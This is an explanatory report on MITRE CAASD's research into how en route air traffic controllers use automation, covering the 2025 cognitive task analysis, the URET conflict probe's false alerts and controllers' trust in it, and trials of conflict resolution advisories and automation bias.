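# MITRE CAASD's research on air traffic controllers and automation

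## MITRE's aviation centre and how it studies controllers' work

The Center for Advanced Aviation System Development (CAASD) is a research centre that designs and studies air traffic control systems for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The MITRE Corporation, a not-for-profit company, runs the centre with FAA funding. Much of CAASD's work concerns automation that advises controllers but leaves decisions to them. This software predicts where aircraft will fly, warns a controller when two may come too close, or proposes a change of route. CAASD's engineers have designed several such tools, and its human factors specialists study how controllers use them.

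Aerospace America's *The MITRE Corporation shows its might in aviation development* dates MITRE's aviation work to the late 1950s and CAASD to 1990. CAASD is legally a federally funded research and development centre, an arrangement that lets a private body do long-term research for a government sponsor. MITRE (2022) announced a nine-year renewal of the contract, through 2030, and Govly's *Definitive Contract #693KA822C00001*, which draws on a procurement database, gives a ceiling of about $2.24 billion. *Shaping the Future of Aerospace* (MITRE, 2025) lists the Traffic Collision Avoidance System among MITRE's achievements. The system tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft that has come dangerously near. CAASD also developed URET, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft and was first installed in an FAA centre in 1996.

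The FAA therefore gets both designs and evaluations of those designs from the same centre. According to a federal contract notice reposted by SAM Daily (2025), such a centre is considered objective because it neither competes with private industry nor manufactures hardware or software. These restrictions remove a vendor's motive, but they do less to counter the attachment engineers may have to their own tools or a sponsor's wish to see its investment work. A favourable finding about a CAASD tool therefore carries more weight when outsiders have also reached it.

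### En route control and its vocabulary

En route controllers keep aircraft apart between airports. They work at about twenty regional centres, each of which divides its airspace into sectors, blocks of sky for which one controller or a small team is responsible. Hall, Grigg and colleagues (2025) describe the two jobs in a sector team in their CAASD study, *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce to Inform Human Performance Modeling*. The radar controller talks to pilots and uses radar to keep aircraft apart. The radar associate sits alongside and handles supporting tasks so that the radar controller can concentrate on the radio and the traffic. When an aircraft nears the edge of the sector, the team hands it off, passing responsibility for it to the next sector.

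Controllers using radar must normally keep two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart unless enough height separates them, usually 1,000 feet. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each approach each other at 16 nautical miles a minute, and would close a 5-mile gap in about 19 seconds. Noticing the problem at 5 miles is too late, so most of a controller's job is looking ahead.

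Researchers borrowed much of the vocabulary for this work from the aircraft cockpit, where automation advanced earlier and further. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of human factors in air traffic control, is a good guide to that vocabulary, though the Council cautions that most of the evidence came from pilots. Members of a House aviation subcommittee prompted the review. According to the Council, the concern was that automation might leave controllers with so small a role that they could no longer monitor the system or step in when it failed.

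Trust is the controller's belief that a tool will perform well. Many controllers at first distrusted automatic handoffs, in which the computer sends the request from one sector to the next, but came to accept them as they saw how much work they saved. Reliance is acting on a tool's output. A controller who clears an aircraft onto a new route because the software shows no conflict is relying on the software, whether or not she trusts it. In an experiment that the National Research Council describes, people chose manual control when their confidence in their own skill exceeded their trust in the automation, and otherwise chose the automation. Controllers may therefore ignore a good tool because they are very able, or rely on a poor one because they are nervous.

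Two of the terms describe relying too much on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output, or rely on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, a controller notices two aircraft on converging tracks, sees no warning, and skips comparing their altitudes. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works, as when a controller busy steering flights around a storm stops looking to see whether her automatic handoffs have gone through. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, finds that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Experiments that the National Research Council reports fit this finding. People who only had to monitor a system were very good at catching its failures, but got worse when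 they also had manual tasks. They also monitored better when the system's reliability varied, presumably because they never came to trust it fully.

Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task places on a person at a given time. Hall and colleagues watched supervisors who judged controllers' workload partly by listening to their frequencies for a rise in long, complicated transmissions. Automation does not necessarily reduce workload. In one researcher's survey of airline pilots, a third agreed that automation reduced their workload and a third disagreed.

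Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the sector and what will happen next. Controllers call it "the picture" or "the flick", and they use features of the display to maintain it. Some put a ring around an aircraft on the screen as a reminder that another may pass close to it. Mode awareness is knowing what state the automation is in, what it has done and what it will do next. For example, controllers can suppress a conflict alert once they have dealt with the situation, and must restore it afterwards. A colleague who takes over the sector in between needs to know that the alert is off. The evidence that people lose track of such things again comes mostly from cockpits. In an analysis of 184 incidents from 1990 to 1994, researchers found that 74 percent involved confusion over the modes of the flight management computer or errors in vertical navigation. The National Research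 Council noted, however, that the control-room automation then expected was far less complex than that computer.

Some engineers now speak of "teaming" with a machine where others would speak of using a tool. With a tool, the person consults the output and does the rest. NASA researchers reserve the term "teaming" for arrangements with two-way communication, agreed procedures for particular situations, and roles that can shift between person and machine as workload changes. MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into design requirements. Its themes include observability, directability (whether the person can redirect the machine) and calibrated trust (trust in proportion to how well the system performs).

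Researchers disagree about whether automated systems can be called teammates, as two of them explain in a post for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*. Opponents argue that they cannot, largely because they lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. Defenders answer that search-and-rescue teams include dogs. Controllers seem to care less about the label than about the conditions for working with automation. *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control* (Svensson and Rönnberg, 2022) reports that controllers who answered a questionnaire wanted to be able to trust the automation and to know the reasoning behind its suggestions. They also wanted always to be able to take control from it, a condition that fits a tool better than a colleague.

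### The cognitive task analysis of 2025

Judging where automation helps or hinders requires knowing what controllers do without it and around it. CAASD had earlier tried to describe this work in a staffing model that estimated how long radar controllers spend on nine tasks. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Task Load Model* chapter, CAASD told an outside committee that these made up about 90 percent of the tasks radar controllers perform. The committee concluded in the Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* that the model improved on its predecessors because it took the complexity of traffic into account. Nine tasks may be enough for estimating hours, but they reveal little about how controllers make decisions.

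A cognitive task analysis lists the steps of a job, as an ordinary task analysis does, and also records the cues, goals and judgements behind them, most of which an observer cannot see. At the FAA's request, Hall and colleagues carried one out for the main positions in an en route centre, including supervisors, the traffic managers who regulate flows across many sectors, and oceanic controllers, who work largely without radar. Earlier analyses had each focused on a particular computer system, whereas this one examined each person's work across every system in use at their desk.

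The team drafted its models with CAASD's own air traffic experts, then checked them by observing controllers at work. In April and May 2025, observers spent three consecutive days at each of three centres, Seattle, Oakland and Miami, and watched about 60 hours of operations. They stood behind controllers and listened to the radio through headsets. A human factors engineer wrote down what the controller was doing while an air traffic expert explained which task it was. A representative of the controllers' union also took part. The team also held guided discussions with staff at each centre about what goes into a decision and how colleagues share or rank their tasks. Hall and colleagues thought these discussions were perhaps more important than the observation, but they are also less reliable evidence, since experts do not always know how they reach a decision.

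CAASD chose the three centres for variety. Seattle and Oakland have mountains, and Oakland also has an ocean. At Miami, the team observed a space launch, which a traffic manager followed live on YouTube while relaying its status to colleagues. CAASD also wanted a centre with staffing problems, but none of the three had them. The models may therefore understate how much people juggle tasks at centres short of controllers. Hall and colleagues saw meaningful differences among the three centres and recommended visiting more.

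The team modelled 633 tasks: 368 for the radar controller and radar associate, 134 for oceanic controllers, 77 for supervisors and 54 for traffic managers. Many came from older job analyses, and the team added what it observed; for oceanic work it had to start from scratch. It concentrated on frequent tasks with a direct effect on operations, and left out on-the-job training and most administration. The list includes steps for emergencies and failed equipment, but Hall and colleagues recommend laboratory simulation for rare events. This is a gap for anyone interested in automation, because good tools seldom fail and 60 hours is a short time in which to observe how people cope with a failure.

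The models have two levels. The upper level consists of flowcharts of what the FAA calls sub-activities, such as resolving a conflict or briefing the next controller, which take from a few seconds to a few minutes. Each box is a task and each branch a decision. The lower level breaks a task down into acts that last from about 50 milliseconds to a few seconds. CAASD modelled these using GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), a technique from the study of human-computer interaction. A goal is what the person wants to achieve, operators are elementary acts of looking, thinking or moving, and methods are sequences of operators. Selection rules determine which method to use when there are several, but CAASD dropped them because the flowcharts already contain the important choices.

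CAASD's GOMS models cannot predict how long an expert will take over a task, although researchers often use GOMS for that purpose. The team wanted to show everything a controller might consider, so it included more mental steps than a practised controller would go through on a given occasion, and adding up the steps would give the wrong time. This choice is sensible for studying decisions, but CAASD's next step is to prepare the flowcharts for IMPRINT, a simulation program that the FAA hopes to use to foresee performance problems. Simulating workload requires durations, which will have to come from another source.

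### Accepting a handoff

Hall and colleagues explain the method using the acceptance of a handoff, a good example because its automation is old and familiar. The sub-activity has six tasks, though no controller does all six for one aircraft: receive a manual handoff, receive an automated handoff, evaluate it, coordinate it, accept it, and reject it.

Suppose that a westbound airliner is approaching the border of a sector.

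1. The request arrives. If it is automated, it appears on the display, and the receiving controller has to notice it, which she does while scanning the edges of her sector. If it is manual, the other controller makes the request in person, by voice.
2. She evaluates it. The model lists her current workload, the weather, the validity of the aircraft's flight plan, and any traffic management initiatives in force (temporary measures such as extra spacing between flights to a busy airport). She consults the traffic display of ERAM, the main computer system in en route centres, and the aircraft list in the En Route Decision Support Tool.
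3. She coordinates if she needs to. With a thunderstorm on the airliner's route, she might agree to take it only on a different heading, and would settle that restriction with the controller who is sending it.
4. She accepts or rejects. If she accepts, she takes control on the terms that standing agreements between sectors and facilities lay down. If she refuses, the aircraft remains the sending controller's problem, and he may have to turn it away from the border.

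The computer now carries the messages here, but the controller still makes the judgement in the second step. That judgement depends partly on how busy she is and how busy she is about to be, which she can tell better than any display can show. This may help explain why controllers came to accept automatic handoffs, which removed a chore but still let them refuse an aircraft. The task list for conflicts follows the same pattern. A controller who gets an alert first evaluates whether it is valid, and projecting an aircraft's path mentally is still a separate task, decades after computers began doing it.

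Twice in the study, people also made up for something a tool lacked. In one case, supervisors decide when to split a busy sector between two teams, partly by using the NAS Monitor, which shows predicted capacity levels for each sector. The display leaves out aircraft flying under visual flight rules. Their pilots are responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, but they may still take up a controller's time. Supervisors know this, so they also look at the radar scopes. This check works because the display always leaves out the same kind of aircraft and supervisors can get the missing information from the scopes.

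The other case comes from Oakland's oceanic area, where the computer system, ATOP, can suggest altitudes for an aircraft. When controllers did not prefer its suggestions, they searched for acceptable altitudes themselves. This is weaker evidence of a fault in the tool, because Hall and colleagues do not report why the controllers disliked the suggestions or whether their own choices turned out better. The preference may reflect local knowledge or only habit. Hall and colleagues present both episodes as examples of situation awareness at work. They did not record how often supervisors looked at the scopes or what happened when one was too busy to look. They also did not measure anyone's trust in either tool, or plant an error in a tool's output to see who would catch it.

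## Conflict warnings, false alerts and controllers' trust

Studies of URET, CAASD's conflict probe, give more direct evidence about trust than the 2025 task analysis, because outsiders watched controllers use the tool and counted how often the controllers acted on its warnings.

The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) got its name from the original plan, in which a controller would enter a route change that a pilot wanted and the software would show whether it led to a conflict. For *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, a San Jose State University study for the FAA, Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005) interviewed 21 people involved with such systems, including three from MITRE. One interviewee recalled that controllers who tried the prototype wanted it to look for conflicts continuously. Another said that controllers at Indianapolis had no time to plan ahead unless the tool also saved them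 work, so MITRE added an electronic list of flights. The list took over much of the job of the paper strips on which controllers kept each flight's details.

### How URET predicts a conflict

URET starts with data from the centre's main computer, then called the Host: flight plans, the changes that controllers have typed in, and radar tracks. It adds forecasts of wind, temperature and pressure, and a file of local rules such as altitude restrictions. Rozen (2001) explains in *Functional Performance Assessment of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET)* that the software uses these to calculate a trajectory, the aircraft's predicted path through space and time. An imaginary box surrounds each predicted position, and its size depends on the aircraft's navigation equipment and on whether it is turning or changing altitude. If an airliner meets a stronger headwind than forecast, URET keeps the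 trajectory as long as the radar reports fall inside the moving box. Once the airliner drops out of the back of the box, URET recalculates the trajectory to fit the radar reports.

The software compares pairs of trajectories to predict where two aircraft would come too close, up to 20 minutes ahead. Centres can switch this off around busy airports, where controllers work from minute to minute and long-range predictions would be of little use.

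URET estimates the probability of each predicted conflict. It shows probable conflicts to the controller immediately but delays showing improbable ones, so that later radar reports can correct a bad prediction. According to Rozen, this delay cut nuisance alerts by about 33 percent. However, it gives controllers less warning when a conflict that looked improbable turns out to be real.

A red alert means the aircraft's predicted paths themselves pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. A yellow alert means only the boxes around the paths come too close, so the aircraft might conflict if they strayed a little. The FAA's current glossary, which Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict* reproduces, puts yellow alerts at predicted distances between 5 and about 12 miles.

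The controller can also test a change before ordering it. If the airliner's pilot asks to climb, she enters the climb as a "trial plan", and URET checks the altered trajectory for conflicts with other traffic. The airliner stays at its current altitude until she clears the pilot to climb.

### Accuracy and its limits

A conflict probe's accuracy is hard to measure because controllers prevent nearly all the conflicts it should predict. Rozen therefore worked indirectly, using MITRE's two five-hour recordings of traffic from August 1999 and February 2000, each with more than 5,000 flights. Rozen measured how far the aircraft strayed from URET's predicted trajectories over time, then used those errors to calculate the probability of an alert for hypothetical pairs of aircraft, both flying at 480 knots and meeting at a range of angles.

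A false alert in this calculation is an alert for a pair that would really pass more than 5 miles apart. For a pair passing at 5.01 miles the probability of an alert was about 50 percent, and it fell to about 1 percent at 15 miles. A missed alert is a pair that comes within 5 miles without a warning by a set time beforehand. The results for the two recordings were close:

| Actual distance at closest point | No alert five minutes before | No alert one minute before |
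|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 5.6% and 6.6% | 1.4% and 1.9% |
| 3 miles | 1.7% and 2.2% | 0.2% and 0.3% |
| 0 miles | 0.4% and 0.6% | 0.01% and 0.03% |

Red alerts appeared on average about 10 minutes before the predicted conflict, with a standard deviation of about 5 minutes.

The method accepts an alert of either colour as a warning when it counts misses, but it counts only red alerts as false alerts. This is why the chance of an alert seems to drop from about 94 percent for a pair passing at 5 miles to 50 percent for a pair passing a few metres wider. A controller who sees both colours therefore gets more false alerts than the 50 percent and 1 percent figures suggest.

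The figures are for software that entered service in late 2000, and they reflect good conditions. MITRE preferred typical days without major weather diversions. Rozen left out flights whose very large errors had a known cause, such as a holding pattern or faulty data, although URET still had to process those flights. The alert rates also don't account for errors in predicted altitude.

At 20 minutes' range, a probe's predictions are too uncertain for it to alert for every pair of aircraft that will pass within 5 miles and for no others. If the forecast wind is wrong by 10 knots, an aircraft will be more than 3 miles from its predicted position by then. Two pairs with the same predicted gap of 6 miles may therefore pass at 4 miles and at 8. If URET alerts on a predicted gap of 6 miles, it catches the conflict but also raises a false alert for the safe pair, and if it does not, it misses the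 conflict. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better prediction reduces both, and so does waiting, but waiting leaves the controller less time to act on the warning.

Designers usually prefer false alerts to misses, since a miss can kill people. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* supports that preference. Systems prone to misses appeared to hurt performance, and a ratio of four false alerts to one miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task.

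### Why most alerts can be false

Rozen's percentages give the chance that a pair of aircraft sets off an alert, not the share of alerts that are false. A controller who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, which also depends on how many safe pairs are in the sky.

Take some invented numbers. Over some period, 10 pairs of aircraft would truly conflict, and 95 percent of them trigger alerts, which makes 9.5 alerts on average. Another 100 pairs would pass safely, but 25 percent of them trigger alerts too, which makes 25. The share of false alerts is then

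25 ÷ (25 + 9.5) ≈ 72 percent,

although the probe has caught nearly every conflict and stayed silent for three-quarters of the safe pairs. With 200 safe pairs instead of 100, the share rises to 84 percent without any change in the software.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) met a related difficulty in *Separation Management* when they examined whether the FAA's later version of the probe was accurate enough to help. They pooled 12 experiments on imperfect automation, from baggage screening to flying. People tended to do better with an aid than without one if it was right in more than about 65 percent of cases, with an uncertainty range of 39 to 72 percent. The probe easily passed that threshold when the researchers counted every safe pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no alert, but failed when they counted none of those pairs. An accuracy figure for a conflict probe therefore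 means little unless readers know which pairs were counted.

### Two accounts of controllers' trust

Rozen reported a consensus from evaluations at Indianapolis and Memphis that URET's alerts were reliable and the tool useful. By May 2001, controllers there had used the prototype for almost a million sector hours. Another CAASD paper, *An evaluation of the use of the URET prototype tool* (Love, Horn and Fellman, 2002), credited URET with benefits for the flying community, using measurements that began in January 1999. An FAA interviewee told Corker and colleagues that the programme measured URET by direct routes and better altitudes, which save airlines money. Those gains do not show whether controllers acted on the warnings.

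In 2004 the San Jose State team visited the Cleveland, Kansas City, Washington and Indianapolis centres and watched 192 controllers in 18 sectors for over 48 hours. An average of 8 to 24 alerts appeared each hour, but the observers saw controllers follow up only eight alerts in total. If the hourly rate held throughout, URET produced roughly 400 to 1,150 alerts, and controllers followed up at most about one in fifty. Evaluating routes was one of the tool's main purposes, but the observers saw controllers use it spontaneously for this only 24 times, or about once every two hours.

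Controllers complained about false alerts, which they considered worst in sectors where many aircraft were climbing or descending. They did not fully trust the absence of an alert either. Some pairs of aircraft that URET showed as safe would stay safe only if the controller acted to keep them to their flight plans. This can happen because the trajectory may include clearances that nobody has yet issued to the pilot, according to a note in *Section 1. ERAM*, a copy of the current FAA rules. One controller objected that URET might predict that a plan would work, but the controller would be held responsible if it didn't: "I'm the one that gets the deal." A "deal" is slang for a loss of separation that goes on the controller's record.

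The display made alerts harder to check. Yellow and blue alerts stood out more against the black background than red ones, even though red alerts were more important. The flight list showed that an aircraft was in conflict but didn't identify the other aircraft, so the controller had to open a separate map to find out.

False alerts alone may not explain the neglect. En route controllers also have an older warning, Conflict Alert, which projects an aircraft's present speed and heading only two or three minutes ahead and makes the labels of both aircraft flash. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of these alerts in en route centres were nuisance alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 Conflict Alerts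 and classed 47 percent of the alerts as false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Often they had acted before the alert appeared. Unlike URET, Conflict Alert concerns the next few minutes and can be checked with a glance at two flashing labels, and these differences may matter as much as accuracy.

The two accounts of URET differ partly because MITRE's evaluators collected controllers' opinions, while the San Jose State observers counted actions. A controller can sincerely call a tool reliable without relying on it. The count also includes only alerts that controllers opened and examined with the route tool. It would miss a controller who noticed a red number, looked at the radar and judged the pair of aircraft safe, even though that is a proper use of the warning.

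The settings differed as well. Controllers at Indianapolis and Memphis had helped MITRE shape the prototype. By 2004 the FAA was using a production version from Lockheed Martin, and three of the four centres the observers visited had never hosted the prototype. Training ranged from basic instruction in operating the screens to lessons in planning with them. In *Case Study of User Request Evaluation Tool*, Bolic and Hansen (2005) also found that use varied between teams and between centres, and often differed from what the designers had intended.

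Neither side was neutral, since CAASD was assessing its own product and the San Jose State team began with hypotheses drawn from earlier research on problems with automation. The team's report seems to survive only in an unofficial copy and reads in places like a draft. Even so, on whether controllers used the alerts, its observations deserve more weight than MITRE's summary of opinion, because they record behaviour and come from outsiders.

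### How heavy traffic degrades the warnings

Corker and colleagues also noticed that URET's alerts got worse as sectors got busier. Suppose a controller turns an airliner 20 degrees to the right so that it passes behind another aircraft, and plans to send it back to its route in three minutes. She gives the instruction by radio but does not type it in, because the turn is temporary and she has other aircraft to deal with. URET now has data showing that the airliner is leaving its route, but not when it will return, so it may predict a conflict with traffic that the airliner will never meet. The controller can see at once that the alert is false, because she knows her plan.

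In heavy traffic, controllers make more of these turns and enter fewer changes, so false alerts multiply and controllers pay less attention to all alerts. Corker and colleagues call this a positive feedback cycle and conclude that the tool helps controllers least when they need it most. Controllers who ignore the alerts also have less reason to keep their entries up to date, which would make later alerts even less reliable. The study reports no counts of entries that could test this last step, but MITRE's own work supports the mechanism. Rozen lists the amount of clearance data that controllers enter among the main influences on the probe's measured accuracy.

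The loop also helps reconcile the two accounts. Rozen calculated accuracy from whole recordings and left out some of the flights that strayed furthest. A controller in a crowded sector judges the tool by how it performs during that busy hour, and much of what looks to her like bad prediction occurs because the tool lacks information about what she intends to do.

### Errors attributed to URET

Corker and colleagues first studied URET's safety record because of a claim that separation errors were increasing at the centres that used it. They examined every error report from Indianapolis and Memphis for 1999 to 2002, and from Cleveland and Kansas City for 2001 and 2002. They found no systematic rise. For instance, Indianapolis recorded 57, 47, 46 and 61 errors in successive years, and Memphis recorded 18, 31, 42 and 22. The comparison does not adjust for traffic and includes no centre without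 URET, so it is better evidence against a large harm than a small one.

Between 2001 and 2002, the total number of errors at Memphis, Indianapolis and Cleveland fell slightly, from 149 to 145, but the number for which reports listed URET as a source rose from none to 36. The FAA was introducing the production version of URET during this period, and a new system can cause new mistakes. But the FAA had also agreed with the controllers' union to grant limited immunity for errors during the introduction, which gave controllers a reason to mention the tool. The reports do not show how much each factor contributed to the increase.

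The most common cause of the errors that reports attributed to URET was visual search, meaning trouble finding the right flight on the screen. Communication was second, at 24 percent, and disagreement between the controller and URET accounted for 2 percent.

Corker and colleagues give the share for visual search as 46 percent in a chart and as 40 and 48 percent elsewhere, so the exact figure is uncertain. In their table of errors, the bottom row is labelled as a total but adds up only the figures for 2002, and the errors with and without URET add up to ten fewer than the total stated for Cleveland. Visual search ranks first on all three figures, but the percentages are only approximate.

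The findings on visual search concern the flight list rather than the conflict warnings. Controllers could arrange the entries by hand, but this became a burden as traffic grew. If the software sorted the list by time in the sector, entries moved while controllers were looking elsewhere, and they had to find them again. Sorting by call sign kept the entries in a predictable order but placed flights of the same airline together, where controllers might confuse them. Just over half of the controllers the team observed chose to sort by call sign.

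### The probe in today's centres

The FAA has since built the conflict probe into ERAM, the system that replaced the Host, as part of the En Route Decision Support Tool. The FAA (2011) added the tool to controllers' rules when it made that change. The current rules, in the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, require controllers to scan actively for alerts and evaluate each one as early as their other duties allow. If a trial plan for a pilot's request shows no alerts, controllers should make every effort to grant the request, unless doing so is likely to cause trouble in another sector. They must also enter changes promptly, which directly affects the feedback loop but is harder when a sector is busy and they are needed on the radio. Controllers can stop the probe for a particular aircraft, but must normally restart it before they hand the aircraft off.

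Complaints about accuracy continued after the change of computer. Rein and colleagues wrote in 2012 that controllers generally believed the probe gave an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts. The researchers also described a simpler obstacle, which was that the alerts appeared only on the radar associate's display, where a controller working a sector alone was likely to look rarely or never.

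The FAA's researchers then tested moving the alerts to the radar display. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), eight controllers each worked a simulated Indianapolis sector alone in 50-minute runs. They used the probe only when its alerts appeared on the radar display. With the alerts there, they took less than half as long on average to correct an altitude clearance that had turned out badly. They accepted the probe even though a fault in the set-up had made its alerts less reliable than those in real centres. They disliked the many yellow alerts, but still wanted some notice of aircraft that would pass just outside the limit.

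The experiment was small, its participants belonged to the national user team for ERAM, and the fault limited the analysis to half of the planned runs. It still suggests that some of the disuse in 2004 came from where the alerts appeared, not only from how often they were wrong. But observers who rated the controllers saw signs of reduced situation awareness when the alerts were on the radar display, because controllers reacted to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves.

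## Suggested solutions, workload and over-reliance

A controller who gets a conflict alert still has to work out how to resolve it. CAASD has also built software that proposes a solution, such as a turn for one aircraft or a lower altitude for the other. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces a scheme that divides work with automation into four jobs: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. URET shares the monitoring but leaves the controller to generate options. She can test an idea as a trial plan, and if it fails she has to think of another. When the software generates options too, she can spend her time judging solutions she did not devise.

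A suggested solution may save the controller effort and turn up an option she would have missed. She may also skip the survey of surrounding traffic that she would have needed to devise her own. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, worried that the controller might become a monitor of the automation. Controllers who did not trust the suggestions might ignore them, and those who trusted them fully might not notice a wrong one.

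### From PARR to Conflict Resolution Advisories

CAASD developed its first tool of this kind, Problem Analysis Resolution and Ranking (PARR), in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and added it to the URET prototype in 1998. In 2003 Aviation Today reported that the FAA and CAASD were developing PARR jointly, and that they were working on severe weather and congestion as well as conflicts. The version of URET that the FAA installed in all its en route centres did not include PARR. CAASD later based a new set of functions, Conflict Resolution Advisories, on PARR.

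The advisories use the same predicted trajectories as URET's alerts. When two trajectories conflict, the software tries changes of altitude, heading and speed for either aircraft. It checks each altered trajectory against the other traffic, as it would check a controller's own trial plan, and ranks the results. It also allows for the delay between the controller's entry and the aircraft's manoeuvre, which it assumes to be 30 seconds in one example.

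Hah and colleagues show a menu of six ranked solutions for two airliners, A and B. The top suggestion turns B five degrees right and sends it direct to a point on its route two minutes later. The next two are a descent to 33,000 feet for A, or the same descent for B. The last three are a faster speed for B, a slower speed for A, and a wider turn for B. The controller can pick one, sort the list by aircraft, or open a separate menu for altitude or heading, where green figures mark choices free of predicted conflicts. Some solutions have two steps, such as levelling off at 39,000 feet and resuming the climb six minutes later. The display then keeps a coloured reminder of the step not yet given to the pilot.

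### The simulation of 2013

The FAA's human factors branch led the test of the advisories, so the test was more independent than CAASD's own trials, though not wholly independent. CAASD supplied the software that detected the conflicts and generated the solutions, MITRE staff helped connect it to the FAA's simulator, and one co-author, Karl Meyer of MITRE, had helped write CAASD's concept for the tool.

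Twelve working controllers, none of them from the Kansas City centre, worked in two of that centre's high-altitude sectors. Each pair had a radar controller and a radar associate. The FAA flags a sector as possibly overloaded when traffic reaches a certain level. In each 50-minute run, traffic rose from about a third of that level to one and a half times that level. The researchers compared runs in which neither controller had advisories, only the associate had them, or both did.

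The baseline was more advanced than the workstations of the time. Even without advisories, both controllers had conflict alerts, trial planning, and menus that coloured each altitude, speed or heading according to whether it would cause a conflict. They could also send text clearances to 30 percent of the aircraft. The experiment therefore measured what ranked solutions add to these tools. Hah and colleagues had no time to include a condition resembling controllers' everyday equipment.

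To find out which conflicts the controllers had to prevent, the researchers ran the same traffic with nobody keeping aircraft apart, and 26 pairs lost separation. The table shows what happened to those pairs when controllers were in charge. The last two rows cover only the 22 pairs that needed intervention in any case.

| Measure | No advisories | Associate only | Both controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
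| Pairs that set off an alert for a predicted gap under 10 miles | 81% | 72% | 70% |
| Pairs that set off an alert for a gap under 6 miles within 6 minutes | 62% | 24% | 23% |
| Average length of the 10-mile alerts | 3.8 min | 2.0 min | 2.4 min |
| Time from first handoff request to first change of path | 10.3 min | 7.7 min | 8.3 min |
| Time left before the expected loss of separation at the latest change of path | 6.4 min | 9.0 min | 8.5 min |

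Every difference from the baseline in the table was statistically significant. With advisories, controllers first acted two to two and a half minutes sooner. Giving advisories to the radar controller as well as the associate made no reliable difference. Hah and colleagues also list fewer short-range Conflict Alerts among the benefits, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = .108).

Controllers acted sooner, but their workload ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. They entered these ratings on a ten-button keypad about every two minutes, and the ratings rose steeply with traffic. Controllers missed 15 percent of the prompts, mostly in heavy traffic, so the ratings are least complete for the periods when help would matter most. The time and distance that aircraft flew did not change significantly either, although CAASD had hoped for fewer delays and less manoeuvring.

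All the participants said they had received too little training. Ratings with the advisories started higher than the baseline and fell faster over the test days. Hah and colleagues assume these ratings would have fallen below the baseline in a longer experiment, but in the later runs they only matched it. With 12 participants, finding no difference is also weak evidence that none exists.

Most opinions were mildly favourable. Controllers rated the advisories' overall effect on their work at an average of 1.08 on a scale from −5 to 5. Seven of the 12 wanted them at both positions, three only at the associate's and one only at the radar controller's, and one saw no need for them. Many complained of crowded menus and too many clicks. One wrote, "It hurts your scan because you rely on it too much."

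Aircraft lost separation 12 times. The researchers blamed controllers for eight of these losses: four in the baseline, three when only the associate had advisories, and one when both controllers did. These counts are too small to show that advisories made the sectors safer. All three losses with associate-only advisories happened in a single run, and two of them followed from one mix-up, in which a pilot answered a clearance meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign.

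### Wrong altitudes and automation bias

By convention, eastbound flights in these sectors cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound flights at even ones. The advisories ranked solutions without accounting for this, so the top suggestion was sometimes an altitude meant for traffic going the other way. Controllers rejected such suggestions and looked for another altitude. Hah and colleagues timed one example, in which this took about 20 seconds.

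An altitude that is wrong for an aircraft's direction of flight may be a bad choice even if it is free of conflicts for the next ten minutes. The convention of assigning altitudes by direction keeps opposing traffic apart even when a controller looks away for a while, and accepting the suggestion gives up that protection. Controllers also disliked suggestions that turned an aircraft in front of crossing traffic, since they prefer to send it behind. They had a technical reason for this caution, because the software's predictions are less accurate along an aircraft's path than to either side of it.

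The experiment could not detect automation bias, so it does not show that controllers are immune to it. A test for automation bias needs wrong advice at known moments, a record of who accepts it, and a comparison with how controllers handle the same traffic unaided. The researchers planted no wrong advice. Radar controllers opened the altitude, speed and heading menus 27 times a run with advisories and 18 times without, while associates opened them 33 and 21 times. The researchers had not yet analysed whether controllers then took the suggested solution, chose their own or only read the list. Without that analysis, it is unknown how much of the faster response came from following the advice.

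The wrong altitude suggestions came closest to a natural test of over-reliance, but they broke a rule that controllers apply all day, so they were among the easiest kinds of bad advice to catch. A suggestion that breaks no rule but rests on a faulty prediction would be harder to spot.

It is also hard to tell when controllers are relying on the absence of a warning. In one baseline run, two aircraft lost separation while approaching head-on, with one climbing unusually slowly through the other's altitude. When the aircraft were 10 miles apart, the controller had not received any warning, and Conflict Alert came on eight seconds after they lost separation. A controller who took the lack of a warning as reassurance would have acted the same way as one who was too busy to look. Eye-tracking might have shown which explanation was correct, but Hah and colleagues published their results before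 analysing those recordings.

### Gawron's reviews of complacency and automation

Most direct tests of over-reliance come from outside the control room. Valerie Gawron reviewed such tests in two CAASD technical reports of January 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong* and a companion on design guidelines. Their evidence comes mainly from pilots and students. Both reports carry a notice that the views are the author's and do not imply MITRE's agreement, so they should not be read as CAASD's position.

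In one experiment that Gawron describes, 40 undergraduates spent two 40-minute sessions watching an automated system for failures while managing fuel and keeping a marker on target by hand. Those who scored above the median on a questionnaire about potential for complacency were worse at watching the system. The researchers concluded that personality helps determine who becomes complacent. But the high scorers were also worse at the manual tracking task, and complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so the complacency questionnaire may partly measure general inattention.

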